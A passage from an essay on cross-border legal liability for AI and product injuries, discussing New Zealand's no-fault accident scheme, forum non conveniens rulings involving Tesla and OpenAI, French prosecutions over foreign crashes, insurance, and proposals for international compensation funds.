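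Some of these patients joined a larger group suing DePuy in England. Jurisdiction was easy to establish, because European rules then in force let claimants sue a company in the country where it was based. University of Aberdeen's *Allen and other v Depuy International Ltd* lists the articles that the court considered. The governing law was harder to determine, but in 2014 a judge held that New Zealand law governed the New Zealanders' claims, under the British statute that New Zealand later used as the model for its own. The British text, in *PART III Choice of Law in Tort and Delict*, contains almost the same rule on personal injury as the New Zealand statute. Even under English law, these patients would not have had strict product liability claims, because DePuy had supplied the implants outside the European Union and the patients had no connection with the EU.

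The patients therefore rewrote their claims to rely on New Zealand's Consumer Guarantees Act, under which they would not have to prove negligence. DePuy replied that New Zealand law also included the statutory bar. But the patients were suing in London, and the bar's wording refers to proceedings "in any court in New Zealand".

In *Allen v DePuy* (2015), Mrs Justice Simler had to decide whether the bar was a rule of substance or procedure. An English court applying foreign law uses the foreign rules on who is liable for what, but follows its own procedure. For example, a foreign time limit on filing documents would not bind it. If the bar was only procedural, the judge would have to ignore it.

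The patients had a helpful precedent. In *Harding v Wealands*, a man injured in a car accident in New South Wales had sued in England. New South Wales law limited the damages he could receive, but the House of Lords treated the limits as procedural and disregarded them. Simler saw a difference between limiting the payment for a loss and removing liability for that loss altogether. Her judgment, published by The National Archives, gives several reasons for thinking that the bar removes liability:

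- It applies automatically, so a defendant need not raise it as a defence.
- Nobody can waive it or contract out of it.
- New Zealand's Supreme Court had held in *Couch* that negligently injuring someone is no longer an actionable tort there unless the case justifies exemplary damages.

A time limit for suing is different, because a defendant can choose not to rely on it and the claimant's underlying right survives.

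Simler also relied on an Australian case from 1998. A New Zealander with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, had sued two companies in New South Wales that supplied the asbestos. The appeal court there held that New Zealand's scheme had replaced the right to damages and that an Australian court had to respect this.

That left the words "in any court in New Zealand", which Simler thought Parliament had used because it did not think it could give orders to foreign courts. She saw no reason why Parliament would have wanted people to avoid the scheme just because a manufacturer was based abroad.

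The patients' expert on New Zealand law, the barrister David Goddard, argued that the bar should protect only defendants who had acted in New Zealand. They pay levies or taxes and can reasonably expect not to face injury claims. DePuy had made its implants in England and paid nothing towards the scheme, so protecting it, he said, would give it a windfall. Simler replied that the scheme depends on who suffers an injury and where, not on who caused it. A manufacturer that exports to New Zealand, she said, can only expect to take the law "as he or she finds it".

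The ruling ended the New Zealand patients' claims for compensation in England, even though the defendant was English and had made the implants there.

### The second attempt, in New Zealand

The patients then sued DePuy in New Zealand, in *McGougan v DePuy*. In October 2016 Justice Collins agreed with Simler that the bar applied even though DePuy had designed and made the implants in England. According to Wynn Williams' *High Court reaffirms New Zealand's stance on suing for personal injury* (2017), DePuy did not carry on business in New Zealand. Collins thought a test based on where the defendant had acted would create too much uncertainty. He also rejected the windfall argument, because Parliament had designed a scheme focused on injured people, and making the firms that might have been liable pay for it would contradict that design. He had seen no evidence that protecting foreign manufacturers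 threatened the scheme's finances.

The patients appealed to the New Zealand Court of Appeal and lost in April 2018. According to the headnote of *McGougan v DePuy International Ltd* (2018), the judges also had to consider whether the patients could reopen a question they had already lost in England.

Simler thought the bar had removed the right to compensation, while Collins thought the claim survived and only the compensation was unavailable. The difference did not matter in New Zealand, where the bar applies on either view, but it could matter in a country whose courts have not yet considered the question. A judge there might treat a rule that leaves the claim intact as procedural and ignore it. Simler's view seems better to me, since Woodhouse wanted to abolish the right to sue rather than only make it harder to use.

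Neither ruling affected exemplary damages. Scoop's *McGougan & Ors v DePuy Int'l Ltd & Accident Compensation* (2016), which reproduces the High Court's press summary, states that the patients could still seek them and ask for a declaration that DePuy had acted unlawfully. To get exemplary damages, they would have to meet the strict test from *Couch* by showing that DePuy knowingly ran the risk. Anyone seeking exemplary damages from a foreign AI developer would have to meet the same test.

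The rulings are convincing as interpretations of the Accident Compensation Act, but the result is hard to defend as policy. A developer that sells a dangerous product to New Zealanders from abroad can avoid paying either levies or damages. New Zealand could change this by charging a levy on imported AI products, without bringing back lawsuits.

### New Zealand air passengers in an American court

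The hip patients had little reason to expect a better result in the United States. In June 1995 an Ansett New Zealand flight with 21 people on board was approaching Palmerston North when its landing gear failed to come down. While the pilots worked on the problem, the aircraft flew into a hill, killing four people. An automatic warning system sounded four seconds before the impact, but factory simulations indicated that it should have sounded at least 12 seconds earlier. Investigators listed the short warning among the causes of the crash, along with the crew's mistakes, but could not determine why the system had failed.

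Injured passengers and bereaved families went to court in Arizona to sue the manufacturers of the aircraft and its equipment. The warning system came from Washington State, and the device it used to measure height came from Arizona. The manufacturers asked the judge to dismiss the case under *forum non conveniens*, an American doctrine that lets a court decline a case if another country would be more suitable. They had to show that New Zealand was an adequate alternative and that convenience and the public interest favoured hearing the case there.

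The plaintiffs replied that New Zealand could not be adequate because it had "legislated tort law out of existence". The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this in *Lueck v. Sundstrand Corporation* (2001). It asked whether New Zealand offered a remedy for the plaintiffs' losses, not whether they could bring the same lawsuit there. The plaintiffs had suffered injuries and lost earnings, and nearly all of them had already received money from ACC. Under an earlier Supreme Court decision, *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno*, a foreign country is inadequate only if its remedy is so poor that it amounts to none. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that they were suing in America because they could get more money there, an argument that could not succeed under *Piper*.

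The judges then compared the evidence in each country. The wreckage, the surviving crew and the passengers' doctors were in New Zealand, and an Arizona court could not force the airline or the New Zealand government to cooperate. Most of the American evidence belonged to the defendants, who could bring it to New Zealand. Arizona also had much less interest in the crash than New Zealand did.

It is odd that the court asked where a trial would be easiest, normally a sensible question, when New Zealand was not going to hold a trial about compensation. At most, the plaintiffs could have sued the manufacturers there for exemplary damages, as they were already suing the airline. The decision makes more sense as a refusal to let people use American courts to top up payments from their own country's scheme.

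Keeping the case in Arizona might not have helped the claimants much, because the appeal court thought New Zealand law was likely to apply. Another American appeal court had concluded in 1982 that people covered by the scheme had no tort claim under that law. But an American judge who applied local law to a local manufacturer's design could reach a different result, so persuading a court to keep the case matters a lot to a claimant.

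### Tesla and OpenAI

American courts have since applied the same doctrine to a fatal accident involving driver assistance. A Japanese court convicted the driver of the Tesla that killed Yoshihiro Umeda on the Tomei Expressway, and Umeda's wife and child sued Tesla in California. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Keeps Japanese Pedestrian-Death Case Out of U.S. Court* (2022) describes the suit as the first about a pedestrian's death allegedly related to Autopilot.

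The family had good reasons to sue in California, where Tesla then had its headquarters and the designers of Autopilot worked. But the judge in *Umeda et al v. Tesla Inc* (Northern District of California, 2020) dismissed the case, ruling that it should be heard in Japan. Witnesses to the accident and evidence of the family's losses were in Japan, and Japanese law made it very difficult to question people there for an American trial.

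The judge attached conditions to protect the family. Tesla had to accept service of the claim in Japan, give up any defence based on time limits for four years, let the family question company representatives under American rules, and accept enforcement of a Japanese judgment in the United States. These conditions solved several problems a Japanese family would otherwise face in suing a Californian developer. They did not guarantee access to former Tesla engineers, though a separate American statute lets people ask a federal court for evidence to use in a foreign trial.

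In *Tomomi Umeda v. Tesla, Inc* (2022), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal but added that it "might have reached a different result" if it had been deciding the question first. Appeal judges give trial judges a lot of freedom on this question, so another judge could give a similar family a different answer.

OpenAI is using the doctrine in a much larger dispute. Victims of a February 2026 mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and their families sued the company in California. They have filed 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Its lawyers argue that any case belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss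 lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

A few days later the province sued OpenAI in California, accusing the company of failing to report violent activity on ChatGPT by the person who carried out the shooting (Jamaica Observer's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting* (2026)). This weakens OpenAI's position a little, because the government with the greatest interest in the dispute has chosen California, whereas in *Lueck* the judges assumed that New Zealand had the greater interest. But OpenAI can easily show that British Columbia is an adequate alternative, because victims can sue for negligence there.

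### Consumer law and foreign manufacturers

Claimants can also use New Zealand law against a foreign manufacturer. The owners of several buildings sued 3A Composites, a German company, over cladding that they said was highly flammable. Its panels had the same kind of plastic core that helped the Grenfell Tower fire in London spread so fast. The owners relied partly on the Consumer Guarantees Act, as the hip patients had.

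In 2022 the High Court held that New Zealand's consumer legislation did not apply to a manufacturer with no presence in the country. The University of Otago's *Does New Zealand consumer legislation apply to a claim* argues that the court misunderstood the relevant principle. The Court of Appeal agreed with that criticism in December 2023 and allowed the consumer claims to continue. Hook (2023), in *The New Zealand Court of Appeal on the cross-border application*, explains that the court based its decision on where the goods were supplied, not on where the manufacturer had acted. Drawing on its earlier decision in *McGougan*, the court said that otherwise different liability rules could apply to "different products on the same shelf".

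David Goddard, the judge who wrote the decision, had been the hip patients' expert witness in *Allen*. His argument there had depended on where the manufacturer acted, but in the cladding case he held that this did not matter.

The two lines of cases are consistent, since both apply New Zealand law to harm from products supplied there. That law's statutory bar applied to the hip patients because their harm was a covered injury, but nothing bars a claim for a dangerous building. If a Californian household robot started a fire, the owner could therefore use the Consumer Guarantees Act to claim against the developer for the damage to her house.

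The decision could also help the chatbot user, whose psychiatric illness the scheme does not cover. A foreign developer could no longer avoid the Act just because it had no office in New Zealand, though it could still argue that an online chatbot is a service rather than goods. The Court of Appeal did not decide what should happen if a manufacturer did not know that anyone was selling its product in New Zealand, or had chosen not to sell there. A chatbot developer that blocks New Zealand addresses might therefore have a defence against a user who got around the block.

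### Deaths in Auckland, Tokyo and Paris

Suppose a Californian developer supplies the same driving system to taxi operators in the three cities, and in each city a taxi kills a local pedestrian although everyone was careful. Each family can go to a court or a public body at home, and local law applies in all three places. French courts apply French law to a victim who lived in France under two older Hague conventions, on traffic accidents and defective products, which Rome II leaves in place.

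| | Auckland | Tokyo | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the family | ACC | The taxi operator, unless it can prove care, someone else's fault and the absence of a defect | The taxi operator's insurer |
| Can the family sue the developer at home? | Not for compensation | Yes, if it can prove negligence or a defect | Yes, if it can prove negligence or a defect |
| Would an American court hear a claim against the developer? | Probably not, as in *Lueck* | Probably not, as in the Tesla case | Probably not, for similar reasons |

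The last row is a prediction and could be wrong for a particular judge. It matches what a federal court in California did when it sent families' claims over flight 447 to France.

In practice, the families in Tokyo and Paris may never need to pursue the developer in California, because the operator is local and insured. The cross-border problem then passes to the insurer. If it finds that the driving system was defective, it can try to recover what it paid from the developer, if necessary by winning a judgment in Japan or France and asking a Californian court to enforce it. California generally enforces final foreign judgments for money if the trial was fair and the foreign court had jurisdiction over the defendant.

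ACC has no such route in Auckland, because it can only take over a claim that the injured person has, and the statutory bar leaves no claim to take over. If the system later turns out to be defective, insurers in Japan and France can shift some of the cost back to California, while in New Zealand the cost stays with vehicle owners, who pay the levies.

### A New Zealander injured abroad

The scheme also covers people who normally live in New Zealand when they have an accident overseas. If a driverless taxi breaks an Auckland woman's leg in Tokyo, ACC can support her once she is home. It does not normally pay for treatment abroad, so she still needs travel insurance. She also has a claim against the Japanese operator, but she has to bring it in the right country.

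If she sues in Auckland, the court will apply the statutory bar because she has cover, even though Japanese law would otherwise govern a collision in Tokyo. If she sues in Tokyo, the court will apply Japanese law, which has no such bar. She is in a better position than the hip patients because her injury happened outside New Zealand.

She cannot keep both sets of payments in full. ACC can require her to pursue the Japanese claim or hand it over, at ACC's expense, and can deduct what she receives from what it owes her. Suppose ACC's support comes to $80,000 and she receives $300,000 from the claim after legal costs. ACC can recover its $80,000, which leaves her with $220,000 of that. If she received only $60,000 from the claim, she would end up no better off than with ACC alone.

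In *Allen*, the patients argued that this power to recover money from foreign claims proved Parliament wanted people to be able to sue abroad. Simler thought the power was meant for cases like this one, where a foreign court applies its own law.

ACC is most useful to New Zealanders who are hurt in an accident that was nobody's fault, in a country where they would have to prove fault to be compensated. ACC still covers them, while others hurt in the same accident may get nothing.

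### A visitor injured in New Zealand

The scheme also covers visitors, since it applies to injuries that happen in New Zealand whatever the victim's nationality, but they get less from it. Suppose a driverless taxi in Auckland hits an English surgeon on holiday. ACC pays for her treatment while she is in New Zealand. It doesn't cover her lost English salary, because she had no earnings in New Zealand, and the bar on suing still applies to her in full.

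She may be able to sue in England after returning home. Mondaq reports that in a case about a fatal car accident in Egypt, a majority of the UK Supreme Court thought a claimant can sue in England if she suffers damage there from an injury abroad. The court confirmed this in 2021. Her lost salary and continuing pain would probably count as damage, though an English judge could still decide that New Zealand is the better place for the case.

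The governing law would then depend on whom she sued under Rome II, which Britain kept when it left the European Union. Article 4 would apply New Zealand law to a claim against the taxi operator, and after *Allen* an English court would apply the statutory bar and dismiss it. Article 5 would cover a claim against the developer for a defective driving system. If the developer also marketed the system in England, English law would govern because she lived there, and the bar would not apply. She would still have to prove a defect or negligence, and it is unclear whether Britain's strict product liability statute would help someone injured by a product supplied in New Zealand.

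An Auckland resident hit by the same taxi could not do this, because New Zealand law would apply under Article 5. A tourist could therefore have a claim against the developer that a local would not have.

American visitors have a further advantage. Under *Piper*, American judges are more reluctant to send their own citizens' cases abroad, so a manufacturer has more reason to settle. The one American passenger on the Ansett flight to Palmerston North settled while the appeal was pending, and the New Zealanders lost.

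## Deploying one AI system under blame-based and no-fault laws

American judges declined to hear the Ansett and Tesla families' civil suits because another country was a more suitable place for the trial. French criminal courts do not apply that test, and they can convict a foreign company over a death on another continent. A firm that offers one AI system in many countries therefore has to consider the risk of prosecution as well as civil claims, even in countries where it does no business.

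### The Swiftair conviction

On 24 July 2014 an airliner flying from Burkina Faso to Algeria crashed in northern Mali, killing all 116 people on board, 54 of them French. Air Algérie ran the route with an aircraft and crew leased from a Spanish company, Swiftair, according to Africanews' *Air Algerie crash manslaughter trial for aircraft lessor starts in Paris* (2026). The crew had left the anti-icing system off. Ice blocked pressure sensors on the engines, and the false readings caused the automatic throttle to hold the power too low. The autopilot kept raising the nose to maintain altitude until the aircraft stalled.

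On 28 September 2026, a Paris court convicted Swiftair of involuntary homicide over the 2014 Mali crash and imposed the maximum fine of €225,000. The captain had not completed an adequate proficiency check, and the crew had missed refresher flights they needed after a period of inactivity (Dominican Republic Post's *Paris court finds Swiftair guilty over 2014 Mali crash that killed 116* (2026)). The court held it was certain that Swiftair's poor training had contributed to the crash. Courts had disagreed when they applied the same causal test to flight 447. allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026) quotes Suzanne Aillot of the victims' association, who said the company had tried to blame the pilots, the autopilot and Boeing.

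Swiftair's main legal objection was that Spain had already cleared it. European Union law forbids a second prosecution for the same acts after a final decision in another member state. But Spain had closed its investigation only provisionally, in 2016, and the French courts held that this decision was not final, according to ch-aviation's *Spain's Swiftair faces backlash from AH5017 crash victims*. The Spanish order also concerned dead employees, not the company, according to eucrim's *Case C-701/23*. The Paris court asked the EU's Court of Justice about this, but that court ruled the questions inadmissible in April 2025. The trial, due in October 2023, took place in March 2026.

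Swiftair had ten days to appeal, and there seem to be no reports that it did. It still says that it followed the safety rules and that the trial should not have gone ahead.

### Why France could prosecute

The French case began because some of the victims were French, according to Leral.net's *Crash du vol Ouagadougou-Alger en 2014* (2026). Under Article 113-7 of the criminal code, as published by Legifrance, French criminal law applies to any offence punishable by imprisonment that anyone commits abroad, if the victim was French at the time. Involuntary homicide is punishable by imprisonment, so it is covered even though a company can only receive a fine.

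For these foreign cases, only the prosecution service can start proceedings, and it first needs a complaint from the victim or the family, or an official report from the country where the offence took place. A French family can normally force a criminal investigation into a death in France, but not into one abroad. A victim challenged this difference, arguing that evidence abroad is hard to collect without a criminal investigation. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2022-1023 QPC* (2022) upheld the difference. The judges reasoned that prosecutors should decide which investigations abroad are worth pursuing, because such investigations are difficult, and that families can still sue in a civil court.

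Suppose a driverless taxi kills a French tourist in Auckland after its Californian developer ignored reports of near misses. New Zealand's scheme covers her death and bars a claim for compensation there. A French prosecutor could still charge the developer with involuntary homicide, and her family could join the criminal case. Even if the developer were convicted, their claim for damages would probably fail, because French courts generally apply the law of the place where a traffic accident happened.

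Japan's criminal law has a narrower reach, covering some serious intentional crimes against Japanese people abroad but not professional negligence. A Japanese prosecutor could bring a case over a death in Tokyo, even if the careless engineering took place in California, but not over the death of a Japanese tourist in Auckland.

Before Swiftair lost in Paris, a court there had convicted Yemenia, Yemen's national airline, over a 2009 crash off the Comoros. Prosecutors had described its pilot training as "riddled with gaps", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *French Court to Investigate Deadly 2009 Yemenia Airways Crash*. All these airline cases rested on specific failures in training or procedures, so they do not show that a French court would convict a developer merely because its system made a mistake.

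If American prosecutors decided not to charge a developer, that decision would give it little protection in France. Arizona's prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber over Elaine Herzberg's death, but that was not a court judgment, so France could still have opened a case if Herzberg had been French.

### Engineers and managers abroad

France can try a company without arresting anyone, and an individual who doesn't attend the trial. Imprisoning a convicted engineer who is in the United States is much harder. The extradition treaty between the two countries requires the conduct to be a crime in both, with a possible sentence of at least a year. An American judge must also find enough evidence to support the charge, and the Secretary of State makes the final decision.

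Article 113-7 has no such requirement, so France can convict someone for conduct that was legal where it happened and then fail to get that person extradited.

Ordinary carelessness that causes a death is often not a crime in America. In California, involuntary manslaughter generally requires criminal negligence, which is considerably worse than ordinary carelessness. French law also requires a serious fault when an engineer caused a death only indirectly, so the two standards may be close. Japan's professional negligence offence has no similar threshold, so a Japanese request based on an ordinary lapse would be more likely to fail.

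The Concorde crash shows how such a case can go. In July 2000 a Concorde taking off from Paris ran over a metal strip that had fallen from a Continental Airlines aircraft and crashed, killing 113 people. In 2010 a French court fined Continental €200,000 and gave John Taylor, an American mechanic, a suspended prison sentence of 15 months. In 2012, after Taylor had spent years as a suspect, an appeal court overturned both convictions but left Continental liable in civil law.

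Technology executives have faced similar cases, though not over a death. In 2010 an Italian court gave three Google executives suspended sentences for breaching privacy law, after users uploaded a video of teenagers bullying a disabled boy. Higher courts later cleared them. In February 2026, French police searched the Paris offices of X during an investigation that included its chatbot, Grok, and prosecutors summoned Elon Musk for a voluntary interview. Investigators can search a company's office if it has one in the country, and executives who need to travel there have a reason to cooperate.

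Fines are also easier to collect inside the European Union. Spain can enforce a French fine under EU rules, but American courts traditionally refuse to enforce foreign criminal penalties. A Californian developer with no assets in France could leave the fine unpaid, though that would hurt its chances of ever doing business there.

Foreign officials have more protection than company staff. After the Senegalese ferry Joola sank in 2002, French judges investigated Senegalese maritime officials, but the Cour de cassation (2018) accepted that they had immunity for acts of state. Officials in New Zealand who approved a dangerous driving system could probably rely on the same principle, which would leave the developer as the more likely defendant.

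### Choosing an operator and keeping records

Before a launch, the developer usually decides whether to run the service itself or have a local company run it. In Tokyo, Waymo has worked with the taxi firm Nihon Kotsu, whose drivers were at the wheel of its cars in early tests. If a Japanese partner ran the driverless service, a pedestrian's family would claim from that partner first, and the developer would mainly face claims over defects.

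Naming a local operator gives a developer less protection from prosecution. Air Algérie ran the route to Algiers, but Swiftair was tried over the crew's training because it had supplied the crew. A developer that controls the software and its updates would struggle to blame a partner that only cleans and charges the cars.

Some firms have instead accepted responsibility. Volvo said in 2015 that it would accept full liability when its cars were driving themselves. In 2025 BYD promised to pay for losses caused by its automated parking in China. Such a promise is easier to make for parking, where most accidents cause scratches, than for motorway driving.

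Records matter most in countries where somebody has to prove fault or a defect. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides in Florida. Tesla said it could not find important crash data, but an expert for the claimants recovered it from the car's computer. In August 2025 a jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The case is a strong argument for keeping the same detailed logs everywhere, because even in New Zealand, where the family could not have sued for compensation, a regulator investigating the crash would have needed the same data.

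Keeping those logs in another country doesn't necessarily put them out of a court's reach. During a dispute with Qatar Airways in London, Airbus argued that handing over documents without a special procedure could expose it to criminal charges under a 1968 French law that restricts disclosure to foreign courts. The English judge refused the procedure, as Cyprus Mail's *Airbus loses bid to use French blocking law in Qatar row* (2022) reports. An AI developer could face the same conflict if it stored its test results in France and a claimant sued in England.

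### What insurance and contracts can cover

Insurance and contracts can shift much of the civil cost of an accident to somebody else, but they offer little protection from punishment. The table shows what usually applies, though the details depend on the country and the insurance policy.

| Cost to the firm | Can an insurer pay it? | Can a contract pass it to another firm? |
|---|---|---|
| Damages to the victim | Usually, up to the policy limit | Yes, but the victim can still sue whoever is liable |
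| Legal defence | Usually | Yes |
| Punitive damages | Depends on the country or American state; not in California | Sometimes |
| A criminal fine | Usually not | Usually not |
| A prison sentence | No | No |
| Loss of a permit | Rarely | Only part of the financial loss |

New Zealand's workplace safety law is unusually clear about what a company can insure against. Insurance against fines has no effect, but an insurer may pay reparation to the victims and the company's legal costs. This makes sense, because the victims need the money whoever provides it, while a fine paid by an insurer gives the company less reason to be careful.

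Insurance for AI is also changing quickly. Some insurers have started selling policies for losses from chatbot errors, while others have begun excluding generative AI from ordinary business policies. A firm may be able to insure its taxis in every country but not the chatbot that answers passengers' questions.

Contracts can also limit what a chatbot's own users recover. OpenAI's 2025 terms for users in most countries capped its liability at $100 or what the user had paid in the previous year, whichever was higher. It had separate terms for Europe, where under EU consumer law a term that excludes liability for a consumer's death or injury is likely to be unfair and so not binding.

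### Withholding a system from a country

A firm can also avoid a country's liability rules by not selling there. AI companies have withheld products from some markets, but the best-known examples involve other kinds of law. In 2024 Meta said it would keep its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the European Union because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Its main dispute at the time was about using people's data for training. Apple delayed several AI features in the EU the same year and blamed competition rules. Companies rarely publish their estimates of injury claims, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much liability affects these decisions.

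Withholding a system can also hurt people. On the earlier figures for the missed-tumour case, a country without the diagnostic model has 40 more late diagnoses per 1,000 patients with tumours. None of those 40 patients can sue the developer, so a developer that considers only its own liability will withhold systems too often. It might instead be able to cover its liability by charging a higher price.

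### Would firms test risky systems in New Zealand?

The opposite worry is that a firm will take a risky system to a country where victims cannot sue. New Zealand looks like an obvious choice, because the hip-implant rulings applied the statutory bar on such suits to a foreign manufacturer. Local levies do little to replace the incentive for safety that lawsuits would provide. At the average vehicle levy, the operator of 500 taxis would pay about $66,000 a year, however often the taxis crashed. The developer would pay none of this unless it also owned the fleet.

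The operator of a driverless taxi still faces other consequences, which can be much larger than a damages award. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding information about the dragging. The company stopped driverless operations across the country, and its chief executive resigned. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine and a $1.5 million civil penalty. It reportedly settled with the victim for at least $8 million. General Motors had put more than $10 billion into Cruise and stopped funding its taxi business in December 2024. GM cited cost and competition, so the accident does not explain the whole loss.

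The right to sue may matter less than it seems. Suppose a trial of driverless taxis has a one-in-ten chance of killing somebody. A death would lead to $10 million in damages in America and none in New Zealand, so moving the trial from America to New Zealand would save an expected $1 million. But if a death in either country would also end a programme worth $500 million, that adds an expected loss of $50 million in both places. The move would then reduce the total expected cost from $51 million to $50 million, or by about 2%.

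The same calculation looks much worse for a diagnostic model. Suppose a developer's careless testing leads to 100 late diagnoses, each costing the patient $100,000. If a foreign court would make the developer pay for all of them, moving to New Zealand saves the developer $10 million. Late diagnoses rarely make the news, and the patients may never learn that better testing would have helped, so the developer may lose nothing else. The bar is therefore more worrying for errors that nobody notices than for those of driverless cars.

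The available evidence does not show a general shift in AI deployment to New Zealand. Driverless taxi companies built their largest early services in the United States and China, even though American juries can award enormous damages. Tesla launched its supervised self-driving system in New Zealand in September 2025, before any EU country had approved it, but it launched at the same time in Australia, where people injured in road accidents can often sue. People drive on the left in both countries, and both had few rules restricting such systems.

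Kitty Hawk, the flying-taxi company backed by Google's co-founder Larry Page, is a better example for those who worry. It began testing an autonomous electric aircraft in New Zealand in 2017. The company and the government emphasized that the country's regulator was willing to work towards approval, which American companies had found hard to get at home. Protection from lawsuits may have helped too, but we can't tell from this case how much each factor mattered.

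New Zealand has already closed part of this gap for medical research. Its accident scheme generally does not cover patients who agree in writing to join a trial conducted mainly for the manufacturer's benefit, so they can sue. Ethics committees also expect the sponsor to provide compensation similar to the scheme's. Foreign companies still run many early trials there, which suggests that fast approval attracts them more than the statutory bar on suing does. A commercial trial of a diagnostic model would probably fall under the same exclusion, but a trial on public roads would not.

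Comparing where firms launch similar systems before and after a country changes its rules on lawsuits would provide better evidence. Until that evidence exists, New Zealand would be sensible to make foreign developers pay for commercial trials on its roads, whether or not the statutory bar attracts them.

### International compensation

Even if every country improved its own rules, some victims would live in places with weak courts and little insurance. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, asks whether countries could jointly compensate people for AI harm that crosses borders. For example, a company in Southeast Asia might build a medical chatbot on an American model. A patient who receives dangerous advice can at least identify the local company, but it is unsettled whether the American developer owes anything.

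Tran sorts risks by how complex they are and how long the response takes. A chatbot error with one known victim is simple and quick to deal with, and private insurers can often cover it. A financial crash is complex and needs a fast response. The spread of biased information is also complex, but it takes years to appear. AI can cause all of these, so Tran doubts that one institution could handle them all.

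The vaccine model suits individual injuries. During the Covid-19 pandemic, international bodies set up no-fault schemes for people in poorer countries who were injured by vaccines. Claimants did not have to prove negligence, and the schemes could reach people in conflict zones or places with weak courts. Manufacturers also faced less risk of lawsuits around the world.

Tran's nuclear model is for much larger accidents. International conventions make the operator of a nuclear plant liable without proof of fault, and send all claims to that operator. Victims normally claim in the country where the accident happened, which avoids most arguments about jurisdiction. Under the Paris Convention and its supplement, the money comes in layers:

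- at least €700 million from the operator's insurance,
- €500 million from the country responsible for the plant,
- €300 million from the member countries together.

For an accident causing €1.3 billion of damage, the insurer would pay €700 million and the national government €500 million. That government and the other countries would share the remaining €100 million. The convention guarantees no money for damage beyond €1.5 billion.

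Sending all claims to one party works for a power station because everybody knows who operates it. Tran points out that an AI system may involve a large model developer and a small local firm that adapts its product. If the treaty made the local firm pay, one serious accident could bankrupt it. Making the developer pay instead would hold it responsible for uses it had never heard of. The countries would also have to define an "AI incident", and compulsory insurance on the scale required for nuclear power could exclude poorer countries.

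Tran expects political resistance mainly over the use of public money. Vaccines protect the public, whereas private companies develop most AI for profit. If governments paid for AI accidents, taxpayers would cover the losses while shareholders kept the gains, and firms might take less care. Tran finds more support for state funding where the government runs the system itself or supervises a trial.

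Rivalry between the United States and China is another obstacle. Each country wants its own AI industry to succeed, and neither has an obvious reason to pay for harm abroad or to share information about its accidents with the other. Tran therefore proposes a mixture of strict liability, shared funds and layered insurance rather than a particular institution.

Nuclear history supports this pessimism. The Soviet Union had joined neither of the main liability conventions before the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, and it never compensated the countries the fallout reached. West Germany paid its own farmers for contaminated crops. An AI treaty without the United States and China would likewise leave other governments paying for harm from systems they neither built nor controlled.
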